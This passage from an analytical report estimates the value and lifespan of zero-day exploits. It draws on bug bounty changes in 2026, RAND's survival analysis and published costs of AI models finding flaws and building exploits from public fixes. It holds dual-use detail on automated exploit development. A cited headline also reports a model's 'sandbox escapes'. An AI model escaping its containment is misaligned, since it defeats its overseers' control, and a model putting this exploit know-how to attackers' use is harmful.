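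The gap is wider for Chrome. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain, plus $250,000 if the chain defeats the memory protection MiraclePtr, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Crowdfense's $3 million for Chrome is six to twelve times as much, so no single multiplier will convert a bounty into a broker price.

Software makers set awards according to what they want researchers to study. Apple offers $1 million for a wireless attack from nearby, although it has never seen a real zero-click attack carried out purely that way. It has cut other awards for flaws in macOS, its computer operating system, as Saleem complains in *Does Apple Hate Macs?* In 2021 the researcher Cedric Owens received $5,000 for a way to bypass Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks downloaded apps. The Washington Post reported that this was 5 percent of what Owens thought the flaw deserved.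 Apple now offers $100,000 for a complete Gatekeeper bypass.

### False reports and real ones

In 2026 several bug bounty programmes cut their payments or limited submissions after researchers began using AI to find and report flaws. Vendors were receiving many more reports of flaws that did not exist, but AI tools were also finding many more real ones. False reports raise the cost of running a bounty but don't change what a genuine flaw can do. A larger supply of real flaws can lower their price, and makes it more likely that someone will find and report a flaw that a government is keeping secret.

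False reports were the main problem at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) is a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. It says that in mid-2025 about 20 percent of curl's security reports were obviously AI-generated rubbish and only about 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming did not stop the reports either.

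Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on January 31, 2026, as daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. By mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, about $1,100 each. A flaw reported the day after the bounty closed earned nothing, though it was just as useful to an attacker. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

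Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying bug bounties in April 2026, even for critical flaws, according to Techzine's *Nextcloud ends bug bounty program due to too many low-quality reports*. In an email to researchers, it blamed generic AI-generated reports that made good ones hard to identify. Node.js, a volunteer project whose software runs many web servers, stopped paying because the donation-funded Internet Bug Bounty had paused and the project had no bounty budget of its own.

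GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, kept its bounty but split researchers into two groups. From July 27, 2026, the public programme pays fixed sums, and newcomers can send up to four reports before they have established a record. Researchers who have already reported enough valid flaws can join a private programme that pays more. GitHub (2026) lists the awards for both.

| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Private programme |
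|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub can pay three or four times as much for the same flaw when a trusted researcher reports it. The researcher's record doesn't make the flaw more useful to an attacker, so the difference must reflect what GitHub saves on review and what it will pay to keep good researchers. Legitimate reports to GitHub had grown, and reports that showed no real security impact had increased sharply.

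In June 2026, Apple limited how many new reports a researcher could have open at once and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period, changes it confirmed to the *Financial Times*, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple has not disclosed the cap, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Apple may also stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated invalid submissions, except for reports proven with a Target Flag or a complete working demonstration.

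Apple's cap on submissions blocked a report of at least one apparently serious flaw. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario, a seven-person security company, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. The company reached the limit after sending Apple five reports that year, so it could not report an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* took up the story. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* reports that Bynario's chief executive put the exploit's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. This estimate comes from an interested party and is not based on a sale. Apple pays $5,000 for a sandbox escape that works only on macOS, a related but narrower product.

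The best evidence of a larger supply of real flaws comes from Chrome. By March 2026, Google had received more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. That count includes bad reports, but fixes rose too. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). That is more than eleven times the earlier average per version. Much of the increase came from Google's own AI tools, one of which found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years.

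That spring, Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome to $500, and researchers complained that some awards had fallen to a tenth of their former level. The maximum for a full Chrome exploit chain stayed at $250,000. The maximum rose from $1 million to $1.5 million for a zero-click exploit that takes lasting control of the Titan M security chip in Google's Pixel phones. Google still expected its total payments to increase in 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*).

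This pattern would be expected if AI had made individual bugs plentiful while complete exploits remained hard to build. But Google also has less need to buy bugs that its own tools would soon find, and it said it wanted short reports with proof because AI could now write the explanations. The lower awards therefore can't show how far a Chrome bug's value to an attacker has fallen. The number of fixes is better evidence that secret flaws in Chrome have become less safe to rely on.

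### Using a bounty in a valuation

A top award can set a floor under the price of a single exploit. A researcher with a valid iPhone exploit chain who was sure of collecting $2 million from Apple would have little financial reason to sell it to a broker for less. The floor is weaker when someone else might report the bugs first, or when the researcher might fail to meet a condition or be ineligible for payment.

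Apple's bounty program gives little support to the value of a model that produces many exploits. Apple's total bounty payments between 2020 and October 2025 would have covered only seventeen awards of $2 million. A state that submitted hundreds of exploit chains for bounties would exhaust any such budget, and many of its reports would describe the same underlying flaws. The state would also lose the access it had acquired the model to get, since Apple would fix each flaw it paid for.

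For most flaws, a bounty pays for a vulnerability report rather than a finished exploit. Bounties can therefore be used to value a model that produces confirmed vulnerabilities for makers to fix, at hundreds or thousands of dollars each. For finished exploits, only awards for complete chains are comparable. Apple's $2 million award falls within the $900,000 to $9 million range that sales and broker lists suggest for a phone chain. Small awards depend heavily on how many reports a maker can review and whether it can find the same bugs itself, so a cut like Chrome's doesn't justify lowering the estimate for a finished exploit unless exploit buyers also start paying less.

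## How long a zero-day stays secret

An exploit that costs $2 million is a poor purchase if the software's maker fixes the flaw a week later. Governments don't publish how long their exploits last, so estimates rely heavily on one private collection. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, analysed that collection and put the exploits' average life at 6.9 years. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016, before AI models could find flaws in large numbers, and the average leaves out some of the ways an exploit can stop working.

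### The exploits RAND studied

The collection came from a group of vulnerability researchers that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some of the researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of BUSBY's products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for part of a capable state's stock. The collection held 207 exploits and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive. BUSBY had an interest in the result, because evidence that flaws stay secret for years strengthens the case for governments to keep them.

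Of the 207 exploits, 93 worked on Windows and 56 on Linux. Only three worked on Android and none is listed for iOS, so the results may not hold for phones, whose exploits sell for the most.

Three analysts spent a week reviewing BUSBY's code and notes. They recorded when a researcher had found each flaw and judged it worth exploiting. They then searched the web and public databases for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw, looking for signs that someone else had found it. They counted a flaw as dead once anyone had described it in public, even if that person took it for an ordinary bug.

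| Status in 2016 | Exploits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | No public trace of the flaw, and the maker still maintains the software |
| Immortal | 13 | No public trace, but the maker no longer issues patches |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found the flaw, and a patch or security notice followed |
| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider described the flaw without anyone issuing a security notice |
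| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself |
| Code refactor | 21 | The maker rewrote the code and removed the flaw without knowing of it |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not settle the status |

The analysts usually lacked permission to test the exploit on the latest version of the software. They would therefore have listed a quietly fixed flaw as living, which makes lifespans look too long. The strict rule about public mentions makes lifespans look too short, since an exploit may keep working for years after someone complains about an odd crash on a mailing list.

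### From 63 deaths to an average of 6.9 years

Averaging only the lifespans of exploits that have been disclosed gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the longest-lived ones, which are still secret. Ablon and Bogart's survival analysis used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or had been disclosed by an outsider. Of these, 63 had been disclosed, after about 2.3 years on average, judging by the study's year-by-year table. The other 64 were still secret when the data ended in March 2016.

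Exploits that were still alive when the study ended also count toward the lifespan estimate. One that BUSBY found four years before the end lasted at least four years, so it counts as a survivor for those years and then drops out. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, builds a survival curve this way. In the first year, 26 of the 127 exploits died, which left 79 percent surviving after an adjustment for the five that dropped out. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 96 died, which lowered survival to 71 percent. A quarter of the exploits were dead by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 years and three quarters by 9.53 years.

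The curve ends before it reaches zero, so Ablon and Bogart fitted another curve to estimate the average life. The fitted curve assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an exploit is equally likely to die in the coming month whatever its age. That rate is estimated by dividing the number of deaths by the total time under observation. The yearly table implies about 434 years of observation across all the exploits, so 63 deaths give a hazard rate of 14.5 percent a year. The average life is one divided by the hazard rate, or 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

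If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the share of exploits still secret after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The table compares this formula with the survival curve.

| | Survival curve | Constant hazard of 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost in the first year | 21% | 13.5% |
| A quarter lost by | 1.51 years | 1.98 years |
| Half lost by | 5.07 years | 4.8 years |
| Three quarters lost by | 9.53 years | 9.6 years |

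The close match in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three exploits were still under observation after nine years, and the 9.53-year figure depends on the death of one of them. About 1.6 years of the average come from the part of the fitted curve beyond year ten, where the study has almost no data.

The formula understates early losses. There were about 23 deaths per 100 years of observation in the first year, compared with 11 to 12 across all later years. One likely reason is that outsiders find the easier flaws first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, measures how hard a flaw is to find by its chance of rediscovery. A state that has just acquired an exploit should expect a risk higher than 14.5 percent in the first year.

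Ablon and Bogart looked for features, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that would predict a long life, and found none that were statistically significant. Linux exploits had an estimated average life of 8.6 years and Windows exploits 6.4 years, but so few of the flaws had become public that the difference could easily be chance.

By 2016, outsiders had disclosed seven of the nine purchased flaws on which BUSBY had built exploits, and code changes had removed the other two. The seven exploits lasted 1.4 years on average, which Ablon and Bogart suggest may be a reason to develop exploits in-house. That average should be compared with the 2.3 years of the other dead exploits, and seven is a very small sample. But the short lives of purchased flaws matter more here than the sample size suggests, because broker prices are for exploits that someone sold. The survival analysis left out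 these seven because they had no starting date. Including them would lower the average life to about 6.3 years.

In these figures, an exploit's life starts when the flaw is discovered, so the time spent writing the exploit shortens its usable life. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days and finished 71 percent of their exploits within a month, though one took 955 days. DeSombre Bernsen's estimate for a widely used product is much longer, at six to eighteen months, partly because the BUSBY figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw. Losing 22 days matters little if an exploit lasts 6.9 years, but it is 12 percent of a six-month life.

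### Why the collision rate is only 5.7 percent

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. This collision rate seems to contradict a hazard rate of 14.5 percent from the same collection.

The difference comes from how they calculated the rate, which Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explain. At the end of each 365-day period, they calculated the share of BUSBY's stock that had died during that period. They then removed the dead exploits, added the next year's discoveries and repeated the calculation. The collision rate is the median of these yearly shares.

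That stock included exploits whose flaws were no longer there for outsiders to find. In a typical year, about 29 percent of the stock were exploits that code changes had already removed or whose status was uncertain. Leaving them out raises the rate from 5.7 to about 8 percent. A flaw that BUSBY found in the last week of the period also counted, although outsiders had only a week to find it.

The median understates the losses in bad years. The median yearly loss was 5.7 percent, but the standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points, so losses in some years were far higher. The understatement grows as the periods get shorter. With 90-day periods the median was 0.87 percent, which would add up to only 3.5 percent a year. With 30-day periods it was zero, because in most months outsiders disclosed nothing from the collection, even though they disclosed about 40 percent of it over the full fourteen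 years.

The collision rate measures how much of a mixed stockpile a state would throw out in a typical year. The hazard rate is the right figure for estimating how long a particular exploit will last in software that its maker still maintains.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports to count how often different parties reported the same serious flaw. In the October 2017 revision, this had happened to 12.7 percent of more than 2,600 flaws.

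| Software | Share of flaws with a second finder |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic | 3.4% |

The first version, from July 2017, put the rediscovery rate for Chrome at about 14 percent. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had mistakenly relied on Google's "duplicate" labels. Google's automated testing had generated many of the duplicates, and in other cases the same person had reported a flaw twice. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave the Chrome rate as 6.2 percent. They raised it to 10.8 percent after checking the records by hand. The revision also dropped an estimate that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret.

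These rates can't be converted directly into lifespans. Nobody has a reason to report a flaw again after it becomes public, so the records cover only the period between the first report and the public notice, while a government may keep a flaw secret for years. The recorded flaws also differ from the ones governments keep. Many were found by fuzzing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, while skilled developers working for governments often look for flaws that fuzzing misses.

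For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of second reports of the same flaw came within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, and then Google and a Finnish security firm both found it within a few days. People often search the same code at the same time with similar tools. This overlap would help explain why BUSBY lost so many exploits in their first year, and it matters more when many people use the same few AI models.

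People who sell exploits give shorter lifespans than RAND. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, the chief executive of the exploit company Exodus Intelligence, put the average at about one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. Brown gave no data. People in the trade may also remember dead exploits more readily than working ones, which could lower their estimates, since BUSBY's dead exploits lasted only 2.3 years on average. Exodus had also announced in 2016 that it would report the flaws in its subscription service to the software's makers after 90 days. If Brown counted those flaws, Exodus had shortened some of the lifespans itself.

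Still, Brown's estimate is closer to what customers seem to expect. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted twelve months. The team preferred its exploits to last only about eighteen months, so that it could sell new ones.

### What public disclosure misses

All of these figures depend on someone making a flaw public. A rival intelligence service that finds the same flaw will keep quiet about it, as Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Clary notes that the RAND collision rate could overstate this risk, because American and foreign agencies have different needs and may search different software.

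The only direct evidence from a government's own stock of zero-days comes from hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues report that, of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already turned up in someone else's attacks and been patched. They warn against reading much into this 20 percent rate, because it comes from only five cases, which may not be typical of the agency's stock.

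An exploit still works when a rival secretly has it too, but it is worth less. The rival can protect its own networks, which may be the ones the state most wants to enter. The rival may also use the exploit carelessly and expose it. As Clary points out, the RAND figures do not cover theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers' tools became public.

### When the flaw survives and the exploit doesn't

A software update can break an exploit, and sometimes remove the flaw behind it, even if nobody else has discovered the flaw. For example, if the messaging app's maker replaced the code that reads the old picture format, the picture exploit would stop working.

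The 6.9-year average does not count exploits lost to code changes, because Ablon and Bogart left the 21 "code refactor" exploits out of the survival analysis. Adding 21 deaths to the 63 in the analysis, with no extra observation time, would give an annual hazard rate of 19 percent and an average life of 5.2 years. The true effect would be smaller, since those exploits also survived for some time before the code changed.

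The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits die because of code changes, but in BUSBY's collection, public disclosures outnumbered code rewrites by 75 to 21. The interviewees may have been counting every update that broke an exploit, even when a developer later got it working again. A buyer would lose the exploit after such an update unless they had a maintenance contract, in which case they would barely notice the break.

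Chains are more fragile than single exploits. If each of three links has a hazard rate of 14.5 percent a year and the links fail independently, the chain breaks at a rate of 43.5 percent a year and lasts 2.3 years on average. For phone chains, the most expensive product on the market, 2.3 years is a better starting point than 6.9. The owner can restore a chain by replacing the broken link, which may be easy or very hard.

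Using an exploit can also expose it. The target may notice a crash, or a security company may recover the code from an infected phone and send it to the maker. None of the researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed they had lost an exploit this way, but they did not know when or how customers used the exploits they sold. BUSBY's data therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

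A state can partly control how long an exploit lasts, but extending its life means spying on fewer people. Suppose, using invented figures, that each operation has a 2 percent chance of exposing the exploit and the state carries out ten operations a year. That would add about 20 percentage points to the hazard rate and cut the average life from 6.9 years to 2.9. If the state saved the exploit for one important target a year, it would add only 2 points, and the average life would still be about six years.

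### The half-day

In *Introducing the Half-Day* (August 2026), Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, proposed calling many of today's zero-days "half-days". A half-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that the exploit's buyer should assume someone else will find the flaw soon.

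D'Antoine argues that many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models that anyone with access can use. The most popular software is the obvious choice for training these models. Governments also pay the most for exploits in that software, so the most expensive exploits would be the first to stop staying secret for long.

For a short time, a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day, and d'Antoine concludes that buyers will have to use exploits quickly. Buyers also face new risks. They may pay for an exploit they already have, or find that a rival has the same one. If the seller found the flaw with another company's AI model, that company may know about it too.

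d'Antoine's essay is an argument from someone who knows the market, and it contains no measured lifespans. Its main evidence is a steep rise over the past year in the number of publicly disclosed flaws in major operating systems and popular applications. d'Antoine accepts that many of those flaws would be of no use in an operation.

For Chrome, the estimate depends heavily on that qualification. Google's security fixes per version rose elevenfold in 2026. If the hazard rate for a secret Chrome exploit had risen as much, it would have gone from 14.5 percent to about 160 percent a year, and the exploit's average life would be seven and a half months. If only a tenth of the additional fixes affected the kind of flaw a state would keep, the hazard rate would have doubled and the average life would be about three and a half years.

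### Whether two models find the same flaws

Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the low overlap between BUSBY's flaws and those the public found. Flaws might be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers find them. AI makes flaws easier to find but doesn't reduce the number in existing software, so it should shorten lifespans a great deal if flaws are hard to find and less if they are plentiful.

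Suppose a browser contains 5,000 usable flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 100 of them a year at random. A state's secret flaw has a 2 percent chance of being fixed in a given year. If AI raises the number of fixes to 1,100 a year, the chance rises to 22 percent. Searches are not random, though, and if the state and the maker use similar models that tend to find the same 2,000 flaws first, the chance is 55 percent. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many flaws a browser contains.

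A state that steals a model would be searching for flaws with an exact copy of the model that the developer and its partners already use to find and fix them. Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. The state could reduce this overlap by giving the model different tools and instructions, or by searching software that the developer's partners ignore, though exploits for that software would probably give access to fewer targets.

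Old flaws are also at risk of being discovered. In the RAND data, an exploit that had survived its first year was less likely to be discovered than a new one, presumably because the usual search methods had already missed the flaw. A new method can find what those methods missed, as Google's AI tools did with the 13-year-old sandbox escape in Chrome.

Makers still have to repair the flaws they find, and d'Antoine sees no clear way for them to automate patches fast enough to keep up with automated discovery. An exploit works until the flaw is patched, so it can outlive the flaw's discovery by weeks or months, and longer on devices whose owners are slow to update. The state holding the exploit would not know during that time that the maker had found the flaw.

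### Finding a flaw from a rumour

Keeping the details of a flaw secret may no longer be enough to prevent someone from exploiting it before a patch is released. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit with only a rough idea of what it was about. The developer could have used it well before the public patch. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who says this seems incompatible with embargoes, the usual practice of keeping a reported flaw private until a fix is ready.

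Even before AI agents, exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced colleague could find a bug just from hearing which piece of code it was in, so many of them refused to discuss their work even in general terms. AI agents let less skilled people find bugs from such hints, and let them follow up every rumour they hear.

Anyone selling an exploit has to tell possible buyers which program it attacks and what it does, which gives each of them enough information to start searching for the flaw. A state that finds its own flaws with a model can avoid giving such hints until it uses the exploit. Its exploits might therefore stay secret longer than purchased ones, unless other models find the same flaws often enough to cancel the advantage.

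Schneier's example concerns one developer and one flaw, so it doesn't show how often a rumour is enough. Neither Schneier nor d'Antoine measured how long exploits now last. The evidence from 2026 gives good reason to expect shorter exploit lifespans in heavily searched software, but it doesn't establish how much shorter.

### Three lifespans for later calculations

The lifespans below are illustrative. Each assumes a constant hazard rate, which will again understate losses in the first months.

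| | Average life | Hazard rate per year | Lost in the first year | Half lost by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 months | 200% | 86% | 4 months |
| Middle | 2 years | 50% | 39% | 17 months |
| Long | 6.9 years | 14.5% | 13.5% | 4.8 years |

A hazard rate can exceed 100 percent because it measures how fast exploits are lost. At 200 percent a year, a state that replaced every exploit as soon as it was lost would need, on average, two replacements a year for each exploit it wanted to keep ready.

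The short life applies to a flaw that a widely available model could find in a browser or another heavily searched program. Raising RAND's hazard rate by the full increase in Chrome fixes gives a life of seven and a half months, and the short life is slightly lower to allow for hints and for exposure through use. The long life is RAND's average. In 2026 it suits software that few people search with AI, and exploits that their owners seldom use.

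The middle life is roughly the geometric mean of the short and long lives. It is close to the 2.3 years that the RAND hazard rate gives for a three-link chain, and it lies between Brown's one year and the three and a half years that follow from a doubled hazard. If a state has found a phone chain with its own model, the short and middle lives are more plausible than the long one, because Apple and Google can search the same code with their own models.

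## What a model produces and what each exploit costs

If exploits last two years on average, a state that wants to keep 20 ready must replace about ten a year. A cyber-capable model helps if it can write the replacements more cheaply than people can. Developers and evaluators have published what it costs to find flaws with AI and to write exploits for flaws that are already public. There are far fewer published costs for the finished exploit chains that governments buy.

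### The cost of a confirmed flaw

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of finding and fixing flaws with a model into five parts:

- Generation (*G*): running the model and its tools until they produce candidate reports
- Validation (*V*): reproducing each candidate and removing mistakes and duplicates
- Impact (*I*): showing that an attacker could use the flaw
- Packaging (*P*): preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for the software's maintainers
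- Review (*R*): the maintainers' work to prioritise, check and release the repair

The cost of generation depends on the number of runs and on how many tokens, or word fragments, the model reads and writes in each. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In an invented example, a run that read 1.5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $20, and a thousand such runs would cost $20,000. Tools, such as the computers that build and test the software, cost extra.

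If the model produces *N* candidates and a share *s* of them prove genuine, then:

cost per confirmed flaw = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*)

If only a share *e* of the genuine flaws can be exploited:

cost per exploitable flaw = (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*)

The cost per flaw that the maker accepts and repairs is (*G* + *V* + *P* + *R*) / (*N* × *s*). Extra candidates can lower these figures only if some are genuine, and each one adds to the cost of validation.

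An attacker can skip packaging and review, since it doesn't want the flaw repaired. It can also drop a difficult flaw and try another, whereas a software maker has to fix any flaw that somebody might exploit. But the attacker has to write a full exploit, which takes more work than showing that one is possible. It also has to pay for reliability, chaining, stealth and upkeep, which a defender doesn't need. The published costs cover some chaining, but little or no work on the other three.

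### Searching for flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $50 understates the cost of finding such a flaw. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding, excluding the cost of checking it.

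The old flaw was the most serious one the search found, but it only lets an attacker crash a machine, which is of little use to an intelligence service that wants to read someone's data. The $20,000 therefore bought dozens of findings but perhaps no exploit that gives access. A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found several important flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one in detail, a 16-year-old flaw that they think would be hard to exploit. Pesoli and colleagues warn that a flaw's age is a poor guide to its worth, and that someone may have known about the flaw privately for years.

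An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the Anthropic team sent Mozilla 112 reports and that the search found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. That is about five reports for each vulnerability. But Carlini and colleagues count all 112 reports as true positives. Both counts can be right if every report described a real bug but most of the bugs didn't affect security. Someone who wants exploits would count only the 22 vulnerabilities.

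The model worked much faster than people could check its results. It reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes. While three researchers confirmed that flaw and wrote it up, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first.

Anthropic did not publish the cost of this search. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume that generating the reports cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that checking each one took half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all the reports would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, and generation and checking together would cost about $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability.

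An attacker could spend less on checking by looking mainly for memory errors, which standard tools detect automatically. This is why Carlini and colleagues found no false positives among the FFmpeg results. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, in which a program works as written but allows something its designers meant to forbid, so a person still has to judge them. People may not need to recheck every flaw's severity, since Anthropic's outside experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports.

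Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than Opus 4.6 did. Mozilla fixed 271 of the model's findings in Firefox 150, rating 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to test whether attackers could use a flaw. Some of the findings were sandbox escapes, which an attacker would have to combine with another exploit. The model also tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed in an earlier redesign, but failed.

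Mozilla doesn't give the cost of running the model, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Most of that work went into repairs, which an attacker could skip. But an attacker would lack the help of Firefox's engineers, whose feedback shaped the system that directed the model's search and removed duplicate findings.

The supply of flaws is evidently large. Selected defenders who were given access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Repairs will make many of these vulnerabilities useless to a state.

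### Turning flaws into exploits

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws it had sent to Mozilla. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Ben Asher and colleagues call them crude. They worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections, including its sandbox, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

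When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model wrote a working exploit 181 times. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports, so many of these exploits must have attacked the same flaws and are not separate products. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of the attempts, but even if they had cost ten times as much as those of Opus 4.6, each success would have cost only about $220.

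Success rates on other tests vary with the targets and the rules. ExploitGym, a test developed by four research institutions, gives a model a known flaw and two hours to exploit it, with some defences switched off. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws (17.5 percent), while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 if exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one are included. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of Chrome's V8 engine in 21 of 41 cases. These cases came from a public list of V8 exploits, which probably favours flaws that people already knew how to exploit.

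In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. It used an approach that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex. A model may therefore be able to do some of the work needed to make an exploit fit to sell, such as making it more reliable, although one case doesn't show how often it can.

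Against real systems with all their defences on, Mythos Preview's results were uneven. In several hours and without human help, it found and exploited a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of certain servers. On Linux, it wrote nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws to take full control of a machine, but the attacker would already need an account on that machine. Several thousand scans also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not exploit any of them. If each scan cost $20, as in the OpenBSD search, three thousand scans would cost $60,000.

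With help from researchers, the model built a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's computer. This was the closest it came to the kind of exploit chain that brokers sell. Carlini and colleagues also mention flaws that let them take full control of smartphones, but they don't describe a remote attack. They give no cost for the FreeBSD exploit or the web page.

### Exploits from published fixes

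A published fix shows the model where the flaw is, so an N-day exploit costs less than a zero-day exploit of the same difficulty. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine to Mythos Preview, which wrote exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The exploits attacked the engine on its own rather than the whole browser.

The model also received 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, without the source code. It triggered 18 of the flaws for about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. It also produced eight full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for $15,700. That is about $2,000 per exploit, around sixteen times the cost of triggering a flaw. An attacker would still need another way to get an account on the target's machine.

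*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that was closer to a real attack. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It built web pages that read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each success took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing.

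The $1,000 figure excludes most of what Epoch AI spent. Its Firefox research, including early tests and an offline environment for the attacks, cost more than $100,000, or over $16,700 for each version attacked. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed, so there is no cost per successful exploit to calculate. A state that attacked many Firefox versions could spread the setup cost across them, which would bring its average cost per version closer to $1,000.

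These exploits also go out of date quickly because Firefox now ships updates every week, and an attack stops working when users receive the fix. If every attempt succeeded, building a new exploit each week would cost about $52,000 a year. Each takes two days to build, so the attacker would have a working exploit on only about five days in seven. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so a later attack would probably need a replacement.

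### Newer and cheaper models

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes it as the company's most capable model for cyber tasks at that time. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox exploit test. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic reports that it is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

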